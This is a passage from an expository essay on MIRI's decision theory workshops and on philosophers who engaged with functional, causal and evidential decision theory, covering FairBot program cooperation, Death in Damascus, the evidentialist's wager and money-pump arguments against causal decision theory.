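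MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Christiano arrived with an idea for a logical system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The group spent the week trying versions that failed, and reached a promising one a day after the workshop was supposed to end. This success led MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013. The April one had twelve participants and lasted three weeks, although only five people stayed throughout. The other four lasted a week each.

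In *2013 in Review*, MIRI said it held the workshops to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to its problems, and make progress on those problems. Each workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials for newcomers. MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December 2013. It thought 60 of the applicants were promising, and 23 of those came to a workshop that year.

MIRI had also held a decision theory workshop in March 2010, before the published list begins. Yudkowsky, Dai, Stuart Armstrong, the independent researcher Gary Drescher and about a dozen others took part. The workshop led to a mailing list where much of the later work on updateless theories took place.

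### Counting the philosophers

Fifteen of the 27 workshops dealt mainly with logic, probability or decision theory. Nine of these belonged to a series called "Logic, Probability, and Reflection", and six were introductory workshops held in 2015. The participant lists for the fifteen contain 74 different names. MIRI gives each person's university or employer but not their field, so we counted philosophers using CVs, dissertations and publications, and found at least five.

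| Philosopher | Workshop | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Kenny Easwaran | Berkeley, September 2013 | Assistant professor of philosophy, University of Southern California |
| Gregory Wheeler | Oxford, November 2013; Berkeley, December 2013 | Research fellow, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy |
| Catrin Campbell-Moore | Oxford, November 2013 | Doctoral student at the same centre |
| Preston Greene | Berkeley, June 2015 | Philosopher at Nanyang Technological University, Singapore |
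| Ben Levinstein | Berkeley, August 2015 | Philosopher at Oxford |

Many people came to more than one of the fifteen workshops. Counting each visit separately, there were 154 attendances, six of them by these five philosophers. Easwaran, Greene and Levinstein attended workshops on decision theory, and Wheeler and Campbell-Moore attended two on logic and probability.

By MIRI's own count, 15 of its 35 workshop participants in 2013 had doctorates: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science and one in philosophy and computer science jointly. Wheeler held the joint doctorate, from the University of Rochester. Easwaran's CV (Easwaran 2023) lists his doctorate as logic and the methodology of science, which MIRI presumably counted as mathematics. Seven more people attended only the first day of a workshop, including Hannes Leitgeb, the Munich philosopher who supervised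 Campbell-Moore.

MIRI regretted that its participants were nearly all under 30 and had published little. It also reported that the researchers it most wanted to work with often found its writing too informal or too unclear to be worth the effort. MIRI had looked for earlier academic work on each of its open problems and always found some. It named two papers by Spohn as earlier work on its approach to decision theory, and his argument about betting on one's own acts came up in Cambridge. But MIRI was mainly looking for mathematicians. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) recorded the view that technical research gave MIRI much more traction with academics than strategy research did.

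### Two programs that cooperate by proof

Easwaran's workshop, from 7 to 13 September 2013, was the first on MIRI's list to focus on decision theory. Its eleven participants included Dai, Drescher, Christiano and Slepnev. According to MIRI, they brainstormed well-posed problems, made some progress on formalising UDT and invented new test cases, including the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. They also extended a result about cooperation between programs that participants in the April workshop had developed from earlier work by Patrick LaVictoire. In its entry for September, MIRI links to no finished paper and says the results are still being written up.

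The result they built on concerns a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs, each of which can read the other's source code before it moves. Since the 1980s game theorists had known one way for such programs to cooperate. Each checks whether the other's code is identical to its own, cooperates if it is, and defects otherwise. But Andrew Critch, who attended several of the workshops, observed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that even a stray comment in one program's code would make the other defect. The programs also can't each simulate the other to see what it does, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

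In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used proofs instead. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it. The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, and at first sight they could just as well both defect as both cooperate.

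In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Löb showed that if a formal system that includes arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about some statement, then it can prove the statement itself. A consistent system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements it can already prove, which is surprising because a proof is supposed to establish the truth of any statement.

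Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does. So if A has a proof, B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. Arithmetic can prove this conditional, because it follows from the two programs' code.
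4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can then prove "A and B" itself.
5. Each FairBot's search therefore turns up a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots don't both defect, because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate and defects only if there isn't one. Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with his permission. The two programs can have different code, even in different programming languages, and within limits they can search for proofs in different formal systems.

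FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof requires a slightly stronger system, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and ruling out such a proof requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent.

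| Move by | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues noted that a limited search would also work if the limit were high enough, and Critch's paper gave a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites later published versions of both papers, the FairBot paper from a 2014 workshop at the AI conference AAAI and Critch's from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Researchers still use the FairBot proof, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through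 it in an appendix.

FairBot's success does not by itself favour FDT over CDT. Suppose someone has to submit a program to play against FairBot. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so the best anyone can get from it is mutual cooperation, and submitting another FairBot achieves that. A follower of CDT would be happy to submit one too, because the opponent reads the code, so the choice of code causally affects what the opponent does. In the twin's dilemma the choice has no such effect, and the two theories still disagree. The proof does establish that cooperation between programs that can predict each other needs neither identical code nor trust.

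Barasz and colleagues thank Easwaran, among others, for comments on their partial results, so at least one philosopher had a documented part in the discussion of this work. The evidence that the workshop influenced Easwaran is weaker. He was already a decision theorist in 2013, but his CV lists no paper or talk with Newcomb's name in the title before the workshop. The first was a talk he gave at the 2015 Cambridge conference and later developed into his classification of Newcomb problems. The workshop may have prompted the talk, but the only evidence for this is the order of events.

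### What followed from the Oxford workshop

Campbell-Moore's case is much better documented. She studied sentences that refer to their own probability. Her doctoral thesis, *Self-Referential Probability* (2016), adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if she is less than 50% confident that she will get the promotion. If Alice knows this and always knows how confident she is, no level of confidence is stable. If her confidence is below 50%, she can work out that she will be promoted, so it should be 100%. If it is 50% or more, she can work out that she won't be, so it should be zero.

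One way out, proposed in the paper that came out of MIRI's first workshop, is to limit the agent's knowledge of her own mind. Alice may be certain that her confidence lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower band around 50%, but she can't be certain on which side of 50% it falls. She can then be exactly 50% confident without contradiction. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, took a different approach based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. She assigns a troublesome sentence a range of probabilities when it can't be given a single one, and she removes the contradiction by restating, in terms of truth, the principle that agents know their own probabilities.

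She also criticised the MIRI paper because its system allows one to be certain that some number has a property, yet give zero probability to the claim that any of the first thousand numbers has it, or any of the first million, and so on without limit. Leitgeb's theory had the same fault, and she showed that her own theory could avoid it.

In this paper, Campbell-Moore thanks the audience at the "MIRI workshop in Oxford", which is direct evidence that she presented the work there. Her topic predates the workshop. In her thesis she credits Leitgeb with the original idea, and her bibliography shows that she consulted the MIRI draft on 10 June 2013, five months before Oxford. MIRI's researchers in turn cited her article in *Logical Induction* (2016), their paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

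Wheeler attended both the Oxford workshop and the one in Berkeley three weeks later. Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear, so in December the participants tried to write up their results at the workshop itself, as *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explains. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists who wrote the seven reports, and Wheeler is not among them. His later publications are largely about imprecise probabilities, a subject he had worked on for years, and none of their titles suggests a link with MIRI's problems.

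### Greene and the success of decision theories

Of the five, Greene wrote the fullest philosophical defence of one-boxing. He attended the decision theory workshop of 12 to 14 June 2015 with Yudkowsky, Soares and eight others. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), a chapter in Ahmed's edited book on Newcomb's problem, argues that we should judge decision theories as a pharmacologist judges medicines, by testing how well they work.

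Greene pointed out that an experiment on Newcomb's problem could vary either the agent's act or the decision theory the agent follows. If the experimenter varies the act and holds constant everything the act doesn't affect, including the prediction, then two-boxing always brings $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory, the prediction changes with it, so agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1 million and the others usually get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concluded that the dispute isn't really about causal and evidential expected value, and that somebody who cares only about causes can still favour one-boxing.

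Greene's approach also differs from EDT on whether to smoke in the following case. Suppose that a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and that smoking itself is harmless. Neither the decision to smoke nor the smoker's decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. If she gives up smoking because of the lesion, she loses the pleasure and gains nothing, so on Greene's approach she should smoke. His approach also differs from EDT in the transparent boxes case, where it favours taking only one box.

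Greene thought the most serious objection was that decision theory is about what is rational given the agent's beliefs, which may be false, and that no one can run an experiment on a point of view. He replied that when philosophers say one-boxers tend to end up rich, they already assume that the predictor is as reliable as the agent thinks. Greene made this assumption explicit by having the tester imagine a situation in which the chances match the agent's beliefs, and work out how followers of each theory would do on average.

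Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he denied that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality as such. By contrast, a demon that killed all followers of CDT would provide no evidence against the theory, just as a trial wouldn't show that a flu medicine is worse than a placebo if someone had poisoned every patient who took the medicine.

Greene then tested three earlier theories of this kind and found problems with each. On David Gauthier's theory, agents should stick to plans that were best at an earlier time, but Gauthier doesn't specify which time. On Edward McClennen's, they should keep the resolutions they have actually made, which doesn't help an agent who first hears of the prediction when she is standing in front of the boxes. On Christopher Meacham's, they should follow the strategy they would have bound themselves to before they had any evidence. Read causally, this makes the answer depend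 on p, the probability, judged from that starting point, that the prediction is still to come. With a near-perfect predictor, one-boxing gains $1 million if the prediction is still to come and costs $1,000 in any case, so it is worth choosing only if p × $1,000,000 > $1,000, or p > 0.001. It is hard to see how anyone without evidence could arrive at a value for p.

Greene then brought in FDT, citing it from manuscripts. He suggested that it might solve Meacham's problem, since it relies on logical connections that hold whether or not the prediction has happened yet. But he did not adopt it, and his view can differ from FDT when the prediction was made before the agent was born. An FDT agent would still take one box. Greene held that, because the agent's decision theory can't have caused the prediction, an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced her and not her rationality.

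A two-boxer can accept all of Greene's experimental results and still deny that getting richer makes one-boxing rational. Greene's main argument is that it would be odd if rationality held people back, so when people don't differ in ability, information or luck, those who do best ought to be the most rational. Many philosophers don't share this intuition. According to a review of *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Greene is among a minority of the book's contributors who apply the idea of rationality first to dispositions, while most apply it to choices.

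Greene had already taken up the theme in his Rutgers doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013), which he finished twenty months before the Berkeley workshop. There he questioned why standard decision theory gives such a privileged place to the moment of decision. In the chapter he thanks Soares and Levinstein, along with Joyce, Ahmed and others. The documents therefore show that he discussed his work with MIRI's researchers and took FDT seriously, but not that the workshop changed his mind.

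Levinstein and Soares both attended the next decision theory workshop, from 28 to 30 August 2015, and later wrote a paper on FDT together. The paper is the strongest sign of a lasting connection with any of the five, though the participant list doesn't show whether the two first met at the workshop.

### From Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon

In the autumn of 2015 Critch and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen ran a weekly seminar at the University of California, Berkeley, on agents that can prove things about themselves and each other. MIRI's *PDTAI* page describes much the same problems that the workshops had covered. By then the workshops had begun to change. One in August 2016 covered decision theory and logical counterfactuals, but everyone there had attended earlier workshops. Most of the others from that year on were about machine learning or other approaches to AI safety. MIRI lists only institutions for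 four workshops in a 2016 colloquium series, so it is unclear whether philosophers attended.

A newer series of meetings has taken up many of the same subjects. The Agent Foundations conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 3 to 7 March 2025, offered 30 to 40 free places. Its organisers invited papers and suggested topics including updateless decision theory, logical counterfactuals and the choice between causal, evidential and logical decision theories. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes the third conference in the series, which Iliad ran from 2 to 6 March 2026, with about 35 places. The planned subjects included decision theory, causality and logical induction.

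The announcements for 2025 and 2026 name no speakers or participants and mention no plans to publish proceedings, so it is unclear from them whether philosophers took part or whether the meetings produced anything public. Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department teaches logic and rational choice, and Wheeler taught both there in 2012–13, but the location is weak evidence that philosophers attended, because everyone who wanted a place in 2026 had to apply through the same form.

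## Papers that crossed the divide

Refereed papers leave a fuller record than workshops because anyone can follow the argument and see whose work it uses. In 2020 and 2021, philosophy journals published four papers that drew on both literatures. When a journal accepts a paper, an editor and usually one or two referees have found the argument clear enough to assess and significant enough to print, though they may disagree with its conclusion. Philosophy journals regularly publish papers that contradict each other, and a referee may recommend an argument because it deserves a reply.

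### Death in Damascus

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) presented FDT to academic philosophers at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduces Levinstein as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the final version in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020). The manuscript for the journal omitted the authors' names and the citations that would have identified them, so the referees judged the argument without knowing that one author ran MIRI, unless they recognised the theory.

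Levinstein and Soares looked for problems where most people would agree on the answer and either EDT or CDT gets it wrong, because intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything. Against EDT they used the termite letter, in which a follower of EDT pays $1,000 for good news about her house, even though the payment cannot affect whether it has termites. The smoker's lesion is a more familiar example, but EDT's defenders can reply that a smoker feels her own craving, and once she has noticed it, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. A homeowner has no comparable way to sense whether she has termites.

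They argued against CDT with a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1978. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where she would go, and he can't change his choice. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. She knows all this, and that Death's predictions are never wrong.

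Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, her options have these values:

- Staying: (1 − q) × $1,000.
- Fleeing: q × $1,000 − $1.

Because Death predicts perfectly, q must equal her probability that she will stay. Whichever option she settles on, the other looks better. If she is sure she will stay, q is 1, so fleeing is worth $999 and staying is worth nothing. If she is sure she will flee, q is 0, so staying is worth $1,000 and fleeing loses her $1.

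Joyce and Arntzenius had each proposed a way out, based on Skyrms's model of deliberation. Suppose the traveller begins 90% sure that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. She should not simply flee, because this result is itself evidence. She thinks of herself as someone who picks the better option, so she should now think it more likely that she will flee, and therefore more likely that Death is in Aleppo. She adjusts q and calculates again, and she goes on until the two options are equally good:

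(1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000 − $1, so q = 0.5005.

Joyce thought the agent may now do either. Arntzenius thought that CDT settles only what she should believe at this point, not which act is rational.

Levinstein and Soares found this unsatisfactory, because the traveller knows she will die in either city and yet may pay $1 to die in Aleppo. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned "flee". Death would have foreseen it, so she would die and lose the dollar. If it returned "stay", she would die and keep the dollar, so she stays.

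Losing a dollar is a weak objection, and Joyce doesn't require anyone to flee. Ahmed had published a more damaging version in 2014, in which fleeing is free and a stranger offers to sell the traveller a coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she buys it and tosses it to decide which city to be in, she has a 50% chance of surviving. If she doesn't buy it, she dies for certain. Suppose survival is worth $1,000 to her, and q is her probability that Death will be in the city where she is now. Under CDT, staying is worth (1 − q) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth q × $1,000, so one of them is always worth at least $500. Tossing the coin is worth only 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, so if she follows CDT she doesn't buy it, and she dies.

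### A dominated act that pays best

Levinstein and Soares granted that some other version of CDT might tell the traveller to buy the coin, so they designed a case, Death on Olympus, that was meant to count against every standard version. The traveller can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death, she lives for ever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she then talks to the gods, which she values at $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 to her and surviving there is worth −$1.

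| She goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death has already decided to go, the agent would do better in either city than on Olympus, so philosophers call Olympus causally dominated. No standard version of CDT permits a dominated act, so its followers go to one of the cities, where Death meets them and they get nothing. The only exception Levinstein and Soares knew of was an unusual theory of Spohn's, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

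Since Death is always right, only three of the nine outcomes can happen: $0 in Aleppo, $0 in Damascus and $500 on Olympus. An FDT agent compares these three and climbs the mountain. An EDT agent climbs too, because climbing is good evidence that Death will be on Olympus. The case therefore counts against CDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT, so Levinstein and Soares needed the termite letter to argue against EDT.

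One-boxing is also a dominated act in Newcomb's problem, so a convinced two-boxer can give the same answer here. If Death is waiting on Olympus, the traveller would live for ever by staying in Damascus, and it is not her fault that he predicted her so well. But this answer is less comfortable than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer is content with taking both boxes even after learning that the opaque one is empty. CDT rules out Olympus but leaves the traveller without a choice she can be content with. If she chooses Damascus, she expects to find Death there and wishes she had gone to Aleppo, and the same happens in reverse if she chooses Aleppo.

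### How FDT depends on the description of a case

Levinstein and Soares imagined Death looking the traveller up in a reliable appointment book. The book lists "Damascus" because her decision procedure returns "stay", so FDT applies even though Death doesn't run a copy of her mind. Accuracy alone does not establish this kind of dependence. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The prediction would then be the same whatever a blue-eyed agent's procedure returned, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

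To apply FDT, an agent must know what depends on her decision procedure, and some well-known cases leave this unclear. In one, from the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she doesn't want to die. Levinstein and Soares preferred to treat being a psychopath as being disposed to act in certain ways. Whether she is a psychopath then depends on what her decision procedure returns, even if she was born that way. Pressing the button would make her a psychopath, so she doesn't press it. They acknowledged that the case can be modeled in other ways.

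They had more trouble with a case that Joyce had discussed at length. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 because the despot takes revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit. An agent who uses the one-in-five rate will value shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters average about −17.

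FDT has difficulty with this case because a lesion cannot change the output of a mathematical function. If the agent always does what FDT recommends, the lesion cannot influence her choice, and the story contradicts itself. Levinstein and Soares therefore added that, with probability y, the agent's wiring makes her shoot or hold back regardless of what FDT recommends, and the lesion affects which she does. With probability 1 − y, she follows FDT's advice. The advice matters only when she follows it, and in those cases there is no further link between shooting and the lesion. Advising her to shoot therefore adds 2 × (1 − y) to her expected payoff, and advising her to hold back adds nothing.

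Levinstein and Soares admitted that agents who shoot may do worse on average than agents who don't, and attributed this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists give a similar explanation for why two-boxers get only $1,000. Shortly before, Levinstein and Soares had criticized CDT because, in a version with a near-perfect correlation, its followers do predictably worse than people who never shoot. Both sides therefore accept that a theory can be right even if a group that ignores it ends up richer. They disagree about which bad results count against a theory, which depends on whether the agent controls the prediction.

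### What the co-authors believe

Judging by the two abstracts, FDT changed little between the conference and journal versions, but its presentation became more modest. The 2017 abstract described the counterexamples to EDT and CDT as "fatal", and the 2020 abstract omitted the word. Levinstein and Soares admitted in the manuscript that FDT is underspecified without a theory of counterpossibles. It also needs an account of when two different procedures are similar enough for one to depend on the other, and nobody has such an account. The journal still published the paper, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, which covers much of the same ground, did not pass peer review at another journal.

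Levinstein apparently thought that functional decision theory (FDT) deserved a careful defence, and he co-wrote one, but he does not accept the theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay on the EA Forum, originally implied that he was FDT's one academic adherent. The corrected version puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero.

Levinstein has continued to use FDT in arguments about other theories. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discussed Lewis's charge that followers of EDT behave like ostriches, acting to get good news instead of good results. They thought Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example. FDT and another recent theory, cohesive decision theory, also recommend one-boxing, so that recommendation doesn't show what is wrong with EDT. They treated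 FDT as a position that specialists have to take into account, whether or not anyone in the profession holds it.

In a note to his paper in the special issue of *Synthese*, Easwaran says he first developed the idea for his classification of Newcomb problems at MIRI's workshop in September 2013. He places the intervention in Yudkowsky's theory at an algorithm's output, and notes that this forces the agent to reason about counterpossibles.

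Easwaran did not conclude that FDT is the correct theory or a mistake. In 2025 he, Levinstein and Ted Shear published another paper on the subject in *Theory and Decision*. Easwaran has linked both papers to the view that CDT can be right about acts and FDT about decision algorithms. On that view, the best algorithm would have the traveller climb Olympus, even though climbing is not the best act.

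### A bet on being wrong about decision theory

*The evidentialist's wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2019), argued that an altruistic causal decision theorist often has a reason to act on EDT even if she thinks it is probably false. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in 2021. MacAskill worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and Aron Vallinder at the Forethought Foundation. The other authors were Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Caspar Oesterheld of Duke University and Johannes Treutlein of the Technical University of Berlin. MacAskill had the central idea and Vallinder led the writing, but according to the paper's last footnote, the other three had each discovered the same argument independently.

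They began with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The transparent box holds one dose. The opaque box holds ten doses if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT gives these values:

- One box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives.
- Both boxes: 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1 lives.

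Taking one box is therefore 8.8 lives better according to EDT, but according to CDT, taking both is one life better whatever the opaque box holds.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT. If she weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, one-boxing has 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in its favour and two-boxing has 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so two-boxing wins easily. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large for the two options to balance.

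MacAskill and colleagues then added future people to the case. There may be an enormous number of them, and some will probably face similar choices and reason about them similarly. If the agent takes one box, that is some evidence that they will too. This evidence doesn't matter under CDT because her choice has no effect on theirs, so CDT's stakes stay at one life. EDT's stakes grow with every such person. If her one-boxing makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to one-box, each adds 1% of 8.8 lives, and 1,025 people raise EDT's stakes to 11.25 times their original size. With more people than that, she should take one box, even though she is 99% sure that EDT is wrong.

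The number needed rises as her confidence in EDT falls, but it never becomes very large compared with the populations the argument considers. Someone who gives EDT a 10% chance needs only three such people, and someone who gives it 0.1% needs about 11,250. MacAskill and colleagues cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. They applied the same reasoning to an agent who is unsure between CDT and FDT, because FDT also takes account of what similar agents do.

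The argument depends on the claim that a person who is unsure about decision theory should hedge, and they gave several reasons to accept it. In one case, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds $1 million or nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking only the opaque box and taking both boxes have the same expected value under EDT, $990,000. Somebody who is 90% confident in EDT therefore loses nothing by EDT's standards if she takes both boxes, and gains $980,000 by CDT's. It seems obvious that she should take both. But if she ought to do what the true theory recommends, and that theory is EDT, neither choice is better.

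In another of their cases, before choosing between the boxes of medicine, the agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. If she should simply follow the true theory, buying the book is a waste of money, because she should immediately take one box if EDT is true and both if CDT is true. But with several lives at stake, most people would think it reckless not to buy it.

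MacAskill and colleagues argued that the two theories' stakes can be compared, because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved has the same value in both calculations. They also denied that comparing stakes always favours EDT. Suppose an agent can take $10,000 for charity from a transparent box, and an opaque box may hold another $20,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and will give his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. His choice always matches hers. By CDT's standards, two-boxing is still $10,000 better. By EDT's standards, one-boxing would be $9,600 better without the twin, but he cancels half of that, so the stakes are only $4,800, lower than CDT's.

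The most serious objection is to hedging itself. To hedge, the agent needs a rule for combining the theories, such as weighting their stakes by her confidence in each. But this rule is also a kind of decision theory, and she can't be certain of it. Some philosophers think she should just act on the theory she finds most probable, which would mean taking both boxes. If she is unsure whether to hedge, she needs another rule for that uncertainty, then another for her uncertainty about that rule, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues called this a major challenge. They assumed for the sake of argument that someone would find a solution, and concluded only that if people ought to hedge, altruists should usually act on EDT.

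Some people may be disposed to do the opposite of what the agent does. If they were as numerous as the people who choose as she does, the extra stakes would cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues thought an exact balance would be a strange coincidence, and that an agent with no reason to think herself unusual should expect more people to resemble her than to oppose her. If she expected the reverse, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT than under CDT.

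An infinite universe causes a different problem, because it would contain infinitely many people like the agent, and the total number of lives saved would be infinite whether they all took one box or both. MacAskill and colleagues addressed this by comparing the expected results within larger and larger regions of space and time around the agent. Once the regions are big enough, one-boxing has the better expected result. But on this method, the value of a world can change if the same people live the same lives in different places. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, though without some such method, many infinite worlds cannot be ranked at all.

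One can accept the wager without giving up CDT, which is unusual in this debate. The wager also separates the question of how to act from the question of which theory is true. MacAskill published his critique of FDT on LessWrong in the same year the working paper appeared. He could consistently argue that FDT is mistaken and that an altruist who gives it some credence should often do as it recommends.

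### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) can say that they make the best of a bad situation in Newcomb's problem, because they never hand over their own money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that leads them to pay. The paper appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Conitzer, a computer scientist, was Oesterheld's doctoral supervisor.

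A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes at $1 each. He may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. They both know her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing money, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. He loses 25 cents on average if he buys a box, so he would do better to buy neither.

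A follower of CDT buys a box all the same. Let p₀ be his probability, before he chooses, that she predicted he would buy nothing, and let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second. He then reasons as follows:

1. The first box has money in it unless she predicted that he would buy it. The probability of this is p₀ + p₂. For the second box it is p₀ + p₁.
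2. The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
3. At least one of the boxes therefore has a 50% chance or better of containing $3.
4. That box is worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so buying it gains him at least 50 cents on average.

He treats the contents as fixed and ignores the evidence his own choice gives about them. As soon as he has paid, he takes that evidence into account and sees that the box is probably empty.

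Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the offer to make the buyer's loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the sale if he pays her 20 cents. He can foresee on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects that purchase to lose him 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many treat accepting one as evidence that an agent is irrational.

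Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) can also disagree with their earlier selves, for example when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer thought the buyer's case was worse. An EDT agent who looks into the boxes gets new evidence about their contents, but nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to explain why the buyer changes his mind.

The seller needs very little skill at prediction, which weakens the possible defence that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. If she is right only 51% of the time, she can still make a profit by putting a little more than $2 in a box instead of $3. People are predictable enough for this in simple games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mentioned an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million. If the buyer is a deterministic computer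 program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could also toss a coin that the seller cannot predict, but CDT does not require him to, because it never values a random choice above the better of the two boxes. The seller can discourage this by emptying both boxes if she sees a coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer then considered a buyer who follows on Tuesday whatever plan CDT would have favoured on Monday. He refuses to pay the 20 cents, because buying nothing is a better plan than paying, but he still buys a box and loses money on average.

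Oesterheld and Conitzer were more hopeful about a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judges each option by its worst case. He buys nothing, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They called their offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but limited the claim to orthodox CDT. By their account, a sufficiently modified theory could avoid the loss and keep two-boxing.

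Abram Demski made a similar argument on the forums. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he argued that a CDT agent can be open to a sure loss when its causal expectations differ from the conditional expectations that EDT uses, and he credited correspondence with Oesterheld. The journal article also cites several works from the MIRI circle, including Yudkowsky's 2010 manuscript on TDT and the paper by Levinstein and Soares. These citations are good evidence that ideas from the forums had reached a philosophy journal, but weaker evidence that philosophers had gone looking for them, since Oesterheld already knew both literatures.

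### Schwarz's reply

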